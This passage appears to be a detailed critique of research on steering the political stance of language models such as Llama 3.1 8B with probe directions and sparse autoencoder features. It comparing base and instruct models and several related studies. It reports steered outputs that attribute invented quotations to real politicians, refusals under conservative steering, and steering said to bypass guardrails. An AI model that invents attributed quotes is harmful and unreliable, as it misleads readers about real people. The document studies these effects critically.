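Because of this mixing, a direction that is excellent for classifying text can change more than the party when a researcher uses it for steering. To turn the Democratic tweet at (−1, 0) into a Republican tweet on the same subject, we would add (2, 0). Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (0, −1) instead. This has the score of a Republican tweet, but the second number is different, so the subject has changed too.

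Tam's sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what her direction contains. Of the ten features that weighed most in predicting party at layer 18, five had a recognisable ideological theme. One responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights and threats to democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A third responded almost equally to angry rhetoric from both parties. Together the features predicted party with an AUC of 0.911, so they capture most of what the probe uses. Moving right along this direction therefore partly means writing about what Republicans in Congress complained about in those years.

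### Reversed positions and invented quotations

Tam tested the direction on 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences, about issues on which the parties have opposing positions. She reports steering strengths of 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length, although she also describes the strength as proportional to the activation's existing party score, which is a different quantity. A list of 4,096 numbers, such as this activation, typically has only about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6 percent, along a direction chosen at random. The party direction isn't random, so the comparison is rough, but even the weakest push may have been large compared with the differences that ordinary text produces. Measuring the push in standard deviations of the party score would show whether it was.

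One prompt was "Medicare for All would". When steered left, Llama wrote that every American would have comprehensive health insurance, and called this more equitable and effective. When steered right, it wrote that Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, had called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and forecast a tax increase of 20 to 30 percent.

Another prompt was "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". The left-steered text cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, for the claim that about 41 million low-paid workers would earn more. The right-steered text cited a study by the libertarian Cato Institute for the claim that the increase would cost the average family about $1,200 a year.

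Tam sorts the effects into three patterns. In these two examples the position reverses. In others, the vocabulary and style of argument change more than the content, as when the model calls Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" or a representative of "the radical left". The third pattern is fabrication. The model quotes real people, mostly from the appropriate camp, but Tam could not trace the statements to anything they had said. She considers this the most harmful effect because a false claim is harder to dismiss when it has a source attached.

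Tam writes that steering reliably flips stances, but she gives no success rate for the 150 prompts, and her printed examples are mixed. Four of the five examples in her main display concern a policy, and the position reverses as expected in two of those four. Tam notes that Llama opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea that came mainly from Democrats, the left-steered text had Barack Obama calling it a grave threat to democracy. The right-steered text mentioned a power grab by Trump and then explained that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. The Obama quotation also weakens Tam's claim that the direction reliably matches speakers to positions.

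She also steered five prompts without explicit political content. Asked what the American Dream means today, Llama described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about the treatment of Black Americans when steered left, and an episode of a conservative podcast about liberty when steered right. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Steering had no political effect on advice about cars or home energy. Tam concludes that the direction selectively affects answers on culturally loaded subjects. But when asked about the challenges facing young people, Llama named affordable housing and jobs with a living wage when steered right, which sounds more like a Democratic speech. With only five prompts and one printed answer to each in either direction, this pattern could easily be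 due to chance.

None of these displays includes the text Llama writes without intervention, so readers can compare left with right but can't see how far either is from the model's ordinary answer. They also can't tell whether steering caused the fabrications, since small models often invent sources and Llama also produced a false newspaper byline under ablation. Several of the texts read like pieces of web pages, including a book blurb, a podcast description and a syndicated column. Steering may have pushed Llama out of its role as an assistant, or Llama might have continued these prompts as documents anyway. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) does print unsteered completions, with the base and instruct versions side by side.

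### What remained after ablation

Ablating the party direction did not make every completion neutral, which suggests that the direction is not the only source of one-sidedness. Of the five ablated completions Tam prints in full, two were neutral. One described Sanders as a senator from Vermont who had run for president, without judging him, and the one on the minimum wage listed gains for low-paid workers and costs for businesses. The other three still took a side, with claims that Medicare for All would be a step back for patients and doctors, that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, and that packing the Supreme Court would be a disaster for democracy.

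Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean, which may all be partly true:

1. The model may lean left as a whole, either because the people who rated answers during alignment training preferred progressive ones or because progressive framing is more common in the training text. Such a lean would be spread through the weights, and removing one direction at one layer would leave most of it.
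2. Party may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest.
3. Later layers may rebuild the signal from other copies of the information, or from combinations that a linear probe doesn't detect.

Only the first explanation involves a default stance, and it fits the printed texts poorly. Tam counts the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning, but it attacks a mainly Democratic proposal, as does the one on Medicare for All. Only the text on Obamacare favours the Democrats' side. All three, however, warn against a change. Like the base model, which predicted a disaster from Medicare for All but defended abortion access, the instruct model may be continuing each opening as people who write such openings usually would.

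Another problem is that ablation sets the party score to zero, but a probe's neutral point is the cut-off between the parties, which may not be zero. If Republican tweets scored 6 on average and Democratic tweets scored 2, for example, a score of zero would be further left than the average Democratic tweet, and ablation would amount to steering left. Setting the score to the midpoint of the two averages would avoid this.

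### Separating a default stance from steerability

Tam's experiment shows that steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write for either party, but not where the model starts. A simple formula separates the two. Suppose the probability that a model gives a conservative answer is

P(conservative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *k*α))

where α is the steering strength, with positive values pushing right. The number *k* measures how easily the model can be steered, and *b* measures where it stands when α is zero. Here are two models with the same *k* of 1:

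| | Steered left (α = −3) | Unsteered (α = 0) | Steered right (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default stance (*b* = 0) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Leans left (*b* = −1) | 2% | 27% | 88% |

The outer columns show that both models can be pushed to either side. The middle column, which Tam's displays omit, contains most of the information about a default stance. The outer columns do show a small asymmetry, because the left-leaning model moves further when steered right than left. But real responses to steering don't follow such a tidy curve, so it's hard to rule out other causes of an uneven response.

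The same distinction matters when researchers use steering as a correction. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used directions derived from political statements to reduce bias in models such as Mistral and DeepSeek. Steering a model toward one side corrects it only if it already leaned toward the other, and would bias a balanced model.

### Seven models in 14 languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) measured models' political positions before any steering. They gave the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, to seven instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The model chooses one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test converts the answers into an economic score from left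 to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. They tested each proposition in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding instructions.

Without steering, the larger models in every family leaned further toward the libertarian left than the smaller ones, and the leans were usually among the strongest in English. Llama 3.1 8B, which Tam studied, was more centrist than the 70-billion-weight version. These results are evidence that the models lean even without steering, although the test forces them to take sides where they might otherwise have given a balanced answer.

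The models' political lean changed with the language of the question. Aya Expanse 8B scored in the authoritarian right quadrant when it answered in Turkish, while its answers in other languages were spread across several quadrants. In Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 languages differed significantly on the social scale and 44 on the economic scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 19 and 2. Some of the differences may come from translation and others from the training texts in each language. Either way, a default stance that depends on the language of the question is hard to describe as the model's opinion.

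Gurgurov and colleagues steered only Llama 3.1 8B. They derived directions for individual attention heads from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and a probe on the best head classified such texts with an accuracy of 0.90. For steering, they used the difference between the two groups' average activations rather than the probes' coefficients, because earlier research had found it more effective. The example with party and subject suggests a possible reason. They shifted the activations of 256 of the 1,024 heads. In English, answers moved toward the chosen side with all 11 wordings. Directions learned from English text also moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

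Steering also made some answers unusable, because the model refused or wrote something irrelevant. These are the average numbers, out of 62, at a strength of 25:

| Language | Unsteered | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

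Zhang suggested that if a model's text breaks down when it is steered to the right, its default stance may be on the left. By that reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B would be on the right in Turkish and on the left in Romanian. That is possible, since the models' unsteered answers vary so much between languages. A more mundane explanation is that directions taken from English fit some languages better than others, and damage the text in different ways where the fit is poor.

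### When a model resists one side

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) found that the same Llama model responded unevenly to steering in English. They took 1,000 political questions from a set Anthropic had published, used 874 to derive steering directions, and tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the other 126. Gemma gave more conservative answers as they steered it in that direction, and it never refused. Llama mostly refused more often instead of giving more conservative answers. Averaged over the steering strengths, it gave no answer in 5.5 to 10.5 percent of cases, depending on the steering method and on whether the prompt included an argument. It also refused often when the researchers simply told it to answer as a conservative, particularly on socially contentious topics.

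Kabir and colleagues believe that Llama lacks the internal features it would need to argue the conservative side, and that some refusals therefore come from inability rather than from a safety rule. Without that explanation, the result might look like evidence of a hidden left-wing stance. In support, they report that the 126 questions activated 18,458 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. When they ablated a small set of Gemma's political features, Gemma also refused more often.

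The ablation result makes it a real possibility that Gemma can't argue conservative positions, but the evidence that Llama can't is weaker. The feature counts come from two different autoencoders, and the one for Llama was trained on the base version. More importantly, other researchers have steered Llama to produce conservative text. Tam's steering produced fluent attacks on Medicare for All and the minimum wage, and Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama's English answers to the right with no refusals. So Llama can argue at least some conservative positions. It may be unable to argue others, or alignment training may have taught it to decline certain requests, such as those about LGBTQ rights. Apparent resistance to steering depends on the questions, the format and the steering method, so it is poor evidence of a default stance.

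### Turning a neutrality feature up and down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an intervention that comes close to changing how balanced a model's answers are without pushing them toward a side. The company steered its chat model Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. It measured the effects with multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each. At strengths between −5 and 5, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, whichever feature was steered, but it fell sharply outside that range.

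Raising the strength of a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47 points and cut anti-immigration answers from 25 percent to almost none. As in Tam's experiment, these results mainly show that the model could be steered in both directions.

Strengthening a feature labelled as political neutrality and independence raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 percent to 50 percent and the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 points. Claude chose the liberal answer more often on both subjects when the feature was weaker, as we would expect if the model leaned left by default and the feature suppressed that lean. Of the steering results discussed so far, this one comes closest to showing a stance beneath neutral answers.

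The result has other possible explanations. The company named features according to the texts that activate them, and it warns that these names may not predict the features' effects. In the same experiment, the anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by 21.6 points, while a feature directly about immigration changed them by only 3.9. The neutrality feature may likewise contain a conservative component, perhaps because American writers who call themselves independents are to the right of the model's usual answers. Or it may make the model choose more randomly, which would move a two-way choice toward 50 percent for reasons unrelated to politics. The multiple-choice format also forced the model to pick a side, as the Political Compass Test does. An appendix to the study (Durmus, 2024) does print the model's unsteered text next to steered versions, a comparison missing from Tam's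 examples.

### Political shifts from directions that aren't political

Steering can change a model's political answers even when the direction used isn't political. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three small models with directions for emotions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a voter-advice questionnaire from Germany's federal agency for civic education. Before each major election, the questionnaire compares a user's answers with the parties' official positions (*Large Means Left*, 2025). In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed answers on particular policies to the left and negative emotions pushed them to the right.

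Steering at these strengths changed some of Mistral's answers on individual policies, but the ranking of the parties that best matched its answers stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The ranking combines many answers, so a few changes may not be enough to alter it. Steering left Qwen 2.5 7B's answers unchanged on 89 percent of the statements and Gemma 2 9B's on 95 percent. This could be because those models have a firm stance, or because the emotion directions don't work well in them.

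Hollbeck and colleagues steered Mistral along a direction between duty-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. This changed the model's moral reasoning as intended but had no clear effect on its politics, so not all steering affects political answers. Steering emotion does, however, and the tweets used to find Tam's party direction differ in mood as well as party, because members of Congress tend to sound angrier when the other party is in power. Some of the change from steering along that direction could therefore come from tone.

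Research on steering's side effects supports the same caution about Tam's changes of register. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two models of similar size on 11 behaviours, from attitudes toward LGBTQ rights to a preference for quick rewards. They compared each steered text with an unsteered answer to the same question. A language model scored the texts on 15 properties that a human annotator had helped to validate, and 424 of 495 tests (86 percent) showed a significant change. Ambiguity rose in 94 percent of the tests that measured it, and contradiction in 91 percent. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose.

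Most of these behaviours have nothing to do with political parties, so register seems to change under steering in general. A change of register after steering along the party direction therefore doesn't show that the model connects that register with a party. Some of Tam's odder results may also be general effects of steering, such as the right-steered text that contradicted itself by placing Bernie Sanders on the radical left and then calling him a moderate in Vermont.

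Stronger steering tends to cause stronger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour on two Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures of success and damage. No method that altered activations produced more of the intended behaviour than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. So a steered model may stop giving balanced answers because steering activated a partisan viewpoint, or because it disrupted the model's ability to weigh two sides, which takes more organisation than arguing for one.

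Yang and colleagues included a control that could help distinguish between these. They shuffled the training examples before computing a direction, so the resulting direction has no intended meaning. Steering the model with such directions on Tam's 150 prompts, at the same strengths, would show how much of the one-sidedness comes simply from disturbing the model. It could also reveal a default stance, if most of the one-sided answers favoured the same party across differently worded prompts.

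## Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training

The steering experiments described so far used models that had already gone through alignment training, so they can't show what that training changed. In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026, later revised), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. She took the party direction from her earlier study of the instruct model, measured where both versions fell along it when reading the same prompts, and then steered both in the same way. She concludes that alignment training left the model's partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes.

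### What Meta trained the model to do

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the training, describes six rounds. In each round, people compared two answers to the same request and recorded which was better and by how much. Meta trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts such preferences, and used it to choose the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers. Meta then fine-tuned Llama on the chosen answers and other examples, and ended the round with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta also tried a reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. The revised text of *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges that Meta chose DPO, but its captions and discussion still attribute the effects to "RLHF", reinforcement learning from human feedback.

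Llama 3.1's alignment training was general training for an assistant. General English conversation made up 82 percent of the preference comparisons and 53 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the rest was mostly code, reasoning, exam-style questions and other languages. The published breakdown has no category for politics. In later rounds, Meta also gave the model instructions while it sampled answers, so that the answers would have the desired tone, style and formatting. Any difference between the versions before and after training could therefore come from learning to be even-handed, to hold a conversation or to format answers.

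### Scores and answers on 84 prompts

Tam wrote 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, about contested issues, historical events, science and everyday matters such as cooking. She gave each to both versions, recorded the activation at layer 18, and computed its partisan score. The congressional tweets' scores provide a scale for comparison.

| | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
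|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 84 prompts | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Instruct model, 84 prompts | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |
| Instruct model, Democratic tweets | | | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Instruct model, Republican tweets | | | 0.080 | 0.097 |

The instruct model's scores cover less than a quarter of the base model's range. The answers changed as well:

| Prompt | Base model | Instruct model |
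|---|---|---|
| The Heritage Foundation promotes | Writes as the foundation, in favour of free enterprise, limited government and a strong defence | Introduces a conservative think tank and lists its positions |
| The ACLU fights for | Writes as the civil liberties group, using "we" | Gives the group's full name and lists its issues |
| Donald Trump's presidency was | Calls it "a disaster for the environment" that Biden is repairing | Gives its dates and begins a list of key aspects |
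| DEI programs in the federal government are | Calls diversity programs "not only a good idea, they are the law" | Describes what the programs are designed to do |
| The best way to cook a steak is | Recommends searing it and finishing it in the oven | Calls it a matter of preference and lists methods |

Tam describes the instruct model's answers to all 84 prompts as neutral, but she reports no scoring rule and no ratings by other people. The printed examples mostly support her description, though some small choices are disputable. For example, the model calls the Heritage Foundation conservative but opens its answer on the ACLU without a political label.

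The base model's scores are much harder to interpret than its text. "The Heritage Foundation promotes" has the highest score, 1.253, which is 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. Four words of an unfinished sentence can't be that much more Republican than the tweets of Republican politicians. More likely, the probe's scale doesn't fit the base model, because Tam trained the probe on the instruct model's activations. She says in a footnote that the base scores should not be read as partisan for this reason, and that such a reading would require a probe trained on the base model. In the main text, however, she writes that the completions match the direction the scores imply and that the correlation appears strong. She supports this with three prompts, about the Heritage Foundation, the ACLU and access to abortion, rather than a correlation across all 84. Each of the three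 names a group or uses a phrase that readers associate with one side, so a base model could score as expected on them through political knowledge alone.

The scores did become less spread out along this direction, and a single extreme prompt doesn't account for it. The Heritage Foundation prompt contributes more than a quarter of the base model's variance, but without it the standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the instruct model's. Tam describes the scores as compressed toward the centre, but the average moved from 0.101 to 0.169, further from the midpoint between the parties' tweets (−0.003). She also doesn't report whether activations became less spread out along directions unrelated to politics, so the compression could be a general effect of alignment training.

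The prompt format could produce the same compression. Llama's chat format surrounds every message with special markers that identify who is speaking, so every prompt in that format ends with the same few tokens. Tam doesn't state which format she used or which token's activation she scored. But several of the instruct model's answers start a new sentence, such as "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", which suggests it received the prompts as chat messages. If she scored the last token, as she had for the tweets, she may have compared the base model's activations at words such as "promotes" and "be" with the instruct model's activations at one marker that all 84 prompts share.

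A shared last token would still carry information about the prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicts between a system's instructions and a user's, used probes at this position to predict which instruction the model would follow, with up to 97 percent accuracy. But the scores could vary less between prompts at a shared marker than at different words. Giving both models every prompt in both formats would show how much of the compression comes from training.

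### Why balanced answers score as Republican

The instruct model's average score of 0.169 is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets. If the tweets' scores follow a bell curve, the average prompt scores higher than about 82 percent of Republican tweets. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that Llama hides a Republican stance behind balanced answers.

That would be a mistake, because the probe's scores are known to indicate party only for texts like those it was trained on. Suppose a score is the sum of a party component, which is −0.08 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, and 0.2 times the text's formality. If most tweets have a formality close to 0, the probe would separate them well by party. But a text with a party component of 0 and a formality of 0.85 would score 0.17, about twice as high as a typical Republican tweet.

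Tam looked for the actual cause with her sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation as a sum of features plus a constant, with some error left over. Multiplying each part by the party direction *w* splits the score in the same way:

score = *z*₁(*d*₁ · *w*) + *z*₂(*d*₂ · *w*) + … + constant · *w* + error · *w*

Here *z* is a feature's strength and *d* is its direction, so *d* · *w* measures how closely the feature aligns with the party direction. On average over the 84 prompts, the features contribute 0.041, the constant 0.114 and the error 0.013, for a total of 0.168, which matches the average score apart from rounding.

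The constant, 0.114, makes up two thirds of the score. Tam interprets it as where congressional tweets fall on the axis, and so as unrelated to the instruct model's own representations. But the average tweet must score between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and the constant is above both. An autoencoder learns its constant together with its features, so the constant doesn't have to equal the average activation.

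The constant also can't explain why the prompts score higher than the tweets, because it is the same for both. If the two parties are equally represented, the parts compare as follows:

| | Constant | Features and error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tweet | 0.114 | −0.117 | −0.003 |
| Average prompt | 0.114 | 0.055 | 0.169 |

The whole difference of about 0.17 comes from the features and the error. Something in the average tweet lowers its score, and the prompts either lack it or contain something that offsets it. To find the cause, Tam would have to compare the features' contributions on prompts and on tweets.

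She instead looks at the features' contributions on the prompts alone. On a typical prompt, about 34 active features raise the score by a total of 0.232, and about 30 lower it by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributes most on 83 of the 84 prompts. Its average strength is 1.2 and its alignment is 0.027, so it adds about 0.03. The tweets that activate it most cover subjects from civil rights to border security, but they share numbered items, cited statistics and formal investigative language. Eighteen of them are by Republicans and two by Democrats. Tam concludes that the feature tracks the formal style that alignment training encourages, and that it raises the party score only because Republicans used this style more often in the tweets. The feature isn't the largest contributor on the prompt about steak, although the instruct model answered that with a numbered list too.

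The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only a small part of the offset. Tam notes that this feature supplies 79.4 percent of the features' total contribution, but that percentage is high because positive and negative contributions cancel, leaving a small total. The feature's 0.03 is only 14 percent of the 0.232 contributed by features that raise the score. The total itself could also be due to chance, since the 64 contributions have an average size of about 0.007 and would typically add up to about 0.05 in either direction if their signs were random.

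A more direct way to find the neutral point would be to run impartial human-written texts, such as encyclopedia entries, through the instruct model in the same format as the prompts. If these also scored about 0.17, the offset would be unrelated to the model's politics. Until someone does this, the balanced answers are better evidence than the score, and most of the offset remains unexplained.

### Policy features that are silent in the instruct model

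To see whether political content was active inside the two models, Tam took the features that helped most in predicting party and selected the five that responded most clearly to political positions.

| Feature | Content of its top tweets | Party of its top 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on Biden | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
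| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

In the base model, these five features were active on some prompts. Feature 9036, for example, was active on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. In the instruct model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts. The instruct model used 244 features, compared with 706 in the base model. Each input has 64 active features, so if these counts are totals across the prompts, the average active feature appeared on about 22 prompts in the instruct model and about 8 in the base model.

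The zeros don't mean that alignment training removed or switched off the five features. The feature numbers match those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam trained the autoencoder on the instruct model's activations, so she evidently reused that autoencoder. She found the features because they respond strongly, and almost always to one party, when the instruct model reads partisan tweets. They don't activate when it reads a short prompt with no attack or slogan, as one might expect even from a model without neutrality training.

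However, some of the features did respond in the base model, which read the same short prompts. A reasonable explanation is that the two models were about to write different things. A base model about to continue in the Heritage Foundation's voice may already represent that voice at the end of the prompt, while an instruct model may represent the list it is about to write. The instruct model's smaller set of active features fits this explanation, but it could also arise if every instruct prompt ended with the same marker.

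Some of the zeros may also come from the autoencoder. It keeps the 64 strongest features for each input and sets all others to zero, so a policy feature that ranks 65th looks the same as one that is absent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, hypothesizes that fine-tuning reweights the base model's features and adds some that are specific to chat. If so, a modest loss of strength could push a policy feature out of the top 64, and an autoencoder trained on tweets may have no feature for the chat-specific behaviour that makes an answer balanced.

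Tam also applied an autoencoder trained on the aligned model to the base model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the opposite transfer in Gemma, from the base model to the chat model. The transferred autoencoder worked about as well as the chat model's own by general measures, but it reconstructed the direction that controls refusals less accurately, with a similarity to the original of 0.86 against 0.98. These figures may not carry over to Tam's transfer, but her comparison could be missing features specific to the base model.

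The feature labels are also uncertain. In her earlier paper, Tam described feature 19268 as responding to voting rights and threats to democracy, and she now describes it as progressive legislative advocacy. Both descriptions may fit the same 30 tweets, but they imply that different prompts should activate the feature. The inactivity of five loosely defined features is therefore weak evidence that the instruct model's activations contain no policy content. Better evidence would come from measuring the strength of these features at every token of the prompt and the answer, before the autoencoder discards the weaker ones.

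### Steering one feature at a time

Tam used steering to test whether the features influence the text. She steered with two of the policy features, three style features (including 32143) and, as a control, the whole party direction. She added each one to the layer 18 activations at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, and had both models complete 12 prompts at each strength, for 360 texts per model.

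At strength 6, the attack feature made the base model call the diversity programs "a joke", while the instruct model still described their purpose. With the progressive feature, the base model called the programs a moral imperative and a strategic necessity, and argued that a ban on federal funding for abortion hurts poor women and women of color. The instruct model again described the programs and called abortion a highly debated issue. Steering with the attack feature had no visible effect on either model's advice about steak.

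In the printed examples, the models clearly differ, but steering reversed the base model's position only once, with the attack feature on the diversity prompt. The base model already supported diversity programs and abortion access without steering, so the progressive feature changed its arguments but not its position.

The instruct model's text also changed slightly. With the attack feature, it wrote that diversity programs aim to create a workplace that respects the differences of all employees. With the progressive feature, it wrote that they address systemic barriers that have held back marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift of framing. This is only one prompt, but the change is in the expected direction, so some of the feature's influence seems to have reached the text.

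Tam concludes that alignment training stopped these directions from affecting the text. She adds that the model's representations still respond to steering, because the partisan score shifts by the same amount in both models. But as Tam notes, the equal shifts simply follow from the arithmetic. They would be the same in a model with random weights, so they are not evidence that partisan structure survived training.

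The reported shifts also don't agree with the rest of the paper:

| Direction | Reported shift at strength 6 | Shift per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Whole party direction | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 9036, attacks on Biden | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 19268, progressive advocacy | −1.28 | −0.21 |
| 32143, formal style | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 25717, energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| 9202, institutional voice | −1.16 | −0.19 |

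If the party direction has length 1, adding 6 times that direction should raise the score by 6, but the reported shift is 12. Feature 32143 has an alignment of 0.027, so steering with it at strength 6 should raise the score by 6 × 0.027 = 0.16, but the reported shift is 0.44. Doubling all the scores would explain the first discrepancy, but it would raise the second expected shift only to 0.32.

This affects the explanation of the offset, which uses the alignment of 0.027, but not the contrast between the two models' texts. If the true alignment were 0.07, feature 32143 would add about 0.09 to the average score, more than twice what all the features together are supposed to contribute.

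### A severed pathway or a weaker one

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam made the same instruct model attack Medicare for All by steering it along the whole party direction. She intervened at layer 18 in both studies. If the later layers no longer turned partisan information into text, this steering should have failed too. Tam argues that amplifying the whole direction bypasses the model's guardrails. That means the direction can still affect the text, so "severed" is too strong, unless differences between the two experiments explain the results.

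| | *The Amplifying Mirror* | *The Neutral Mask* |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whole party direction | Single features, with the whole direction as a control |
| Strength | 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length | A fixed length of up to 6 |
| Number of prompts | 150 | 12 |
| Form of the printed texts | Mostly continue the prompt | Mostly read like an assistant's answers |
| Instruct model's text | Often partisan | Balanced |

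The strengths are hard to compare because Tam doesn't report how long the activations are. A push of 6 is 30 percent of an activation of length 20, and 15 percent of one of length 40. If typical activations are much longer than these, the later experiment used a much weaker push than the earlier one.

By the reported figures, a push along the whole party direction shifts the party score about eight times as far as a push of equal length along the attack feature. Most of a push along any single feature is at right angles to the party direction. Matching the effect of the whole direction at strength 6 would require pushing the attack feature at a strength of about 49, which might well make the text incoherent.

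A weaker connection could explain both results. Suppose the base model writes partisan text once steering shifts its score by 1, while the instruct model needs a shift of 5. Steering with the attack feature, which shifts the score by 1.46, would then change only the base model's text. Steering along the whole direction, which shifts it by 12, would change the text of both models. Alignment training would have raised the threshold without cutting the connection. The feature's shift was still large by one measure, nearly nine times the gap between the two parties' average tweets, so Tam's experiment provides evidence that the instruct model is harder to steer.

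The prompt format may matter more than the steering strength. In the earlier study, the instruct model usually continued the prompt as if it were an unfinished document, and some of its texts stayed one-sided even under ablation. This suggests that an instruct model given plain text may behave partly like a base model. Meta fine-tuned Llama on conversations, so the model may have learned to be balanced mainly when acting as an assistant. If so, leaving out the chat markers could bring back partisan text without any steering.

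But the format can't explain all the evidence. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the same instruct model, its English answers to a political questionnaire moved to the chosen side. Their steering changed many attention heads instead of one feature at one layer, and the questionnaire didn't allow balanced answers. Still, political directions influenced the instruct model's answers while it was following instructions.

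Tam may already have the data to settle much of this. Her control steered both models along the whole party direction, with the same 12 prompts and presumably in the same format as the single features. She reports the shifts in score for this control but prints none of the texts. If the instruct model's texts were partisan, the pathway is intact and single features are too weak to activate it. If the texts were balanced despite a shift of 12, the format or the relative strength must explain why the earlier study produced partisan ones. Testing both kinds of direction in both formats, with strengths matched by length and again by score, would separate these explanations.

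### What a probe trained on the base model would add

The claim that alignment training left the partisan structure intact requires evidence that the structure existed beforehand. Tam never located a party direction in the base model. She writes that the direction and the features are present before and after alignment training, but any list of 4,096 numbers defines a direction in both models, whether or not either model uses it. The autoencoder's features are also fixed once it has been trained. Alignment training could preserve or remove only the relation between these directions and how the model processes political text.

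Such relations survive alignment training for some properties but not others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted two directions from both Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version. One separated true statements from false ones, and the other harmful requests, which a chat model should refuse, from harmless ones. They then used the base model's directions on the instruct model and compared the results with those from the instruct model's own directions.

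| Test on the instruct model | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying statements about cities as true or false | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Steering between "true" and "false" on those statements (1 is the maximum effect) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refusals of harmful requests after ablation (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after steering (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

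The truth direction transferred almost perfectly, but the refusal direction hardly transferred at all. Party might behave like truth, since recognising a tweet's politics draws on knowledge that a network acquires in pre-training. Giving balanced answers might be more like refusing, a behaviour that alignment training largely creates. If both guesses are right, Tam is probably right that partisan structure survives, although her experiment doesn't establish it.

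Tam applied a direction learned from the instruct model to the base model. This calls for caution, because the direction may depend partly on representations that the base model lacks. Du and colleagues also copied activations between the two models while the models judged statements. Copying from base to instruct nearly always worked, but copying from instruct to base often failed. The researchers conclude that alignment training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones as well.

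Tam could train a probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets to compare how well probes predict party before and after alignment training. If the AUC were 0.935 for both versions, she could say that training had preserved this information. A lower AUC for the base model would suggest that training had made party easier to predict from the activations, while a higher AUC would suggest that training had erased some of the distinction between parties.

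Such a probe would also make the compression interpretable. Tam could score the 84 prompts in each model with that model's own probe, then divide their spread by the gap between the two parties' tweets in that model. The result would show whether the prompts differ less in party terms after alignment training or whether the base model's activations just lie further apart on an unsuitable scale. The scores would also show whether the Heritage Foundation prompt still scores as more Republican than any tweet.

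A better test than comparing the angle between the two probes' directions would be to use each probe on the other model's tweets, and then steer each model with both directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that three standard methods found geometrically distinct directions for the same property in the same model, with accuracies of 81, 92 and 97 percent at their best layers. Two directions can therefore differ because of the method, even if training moved nothing.

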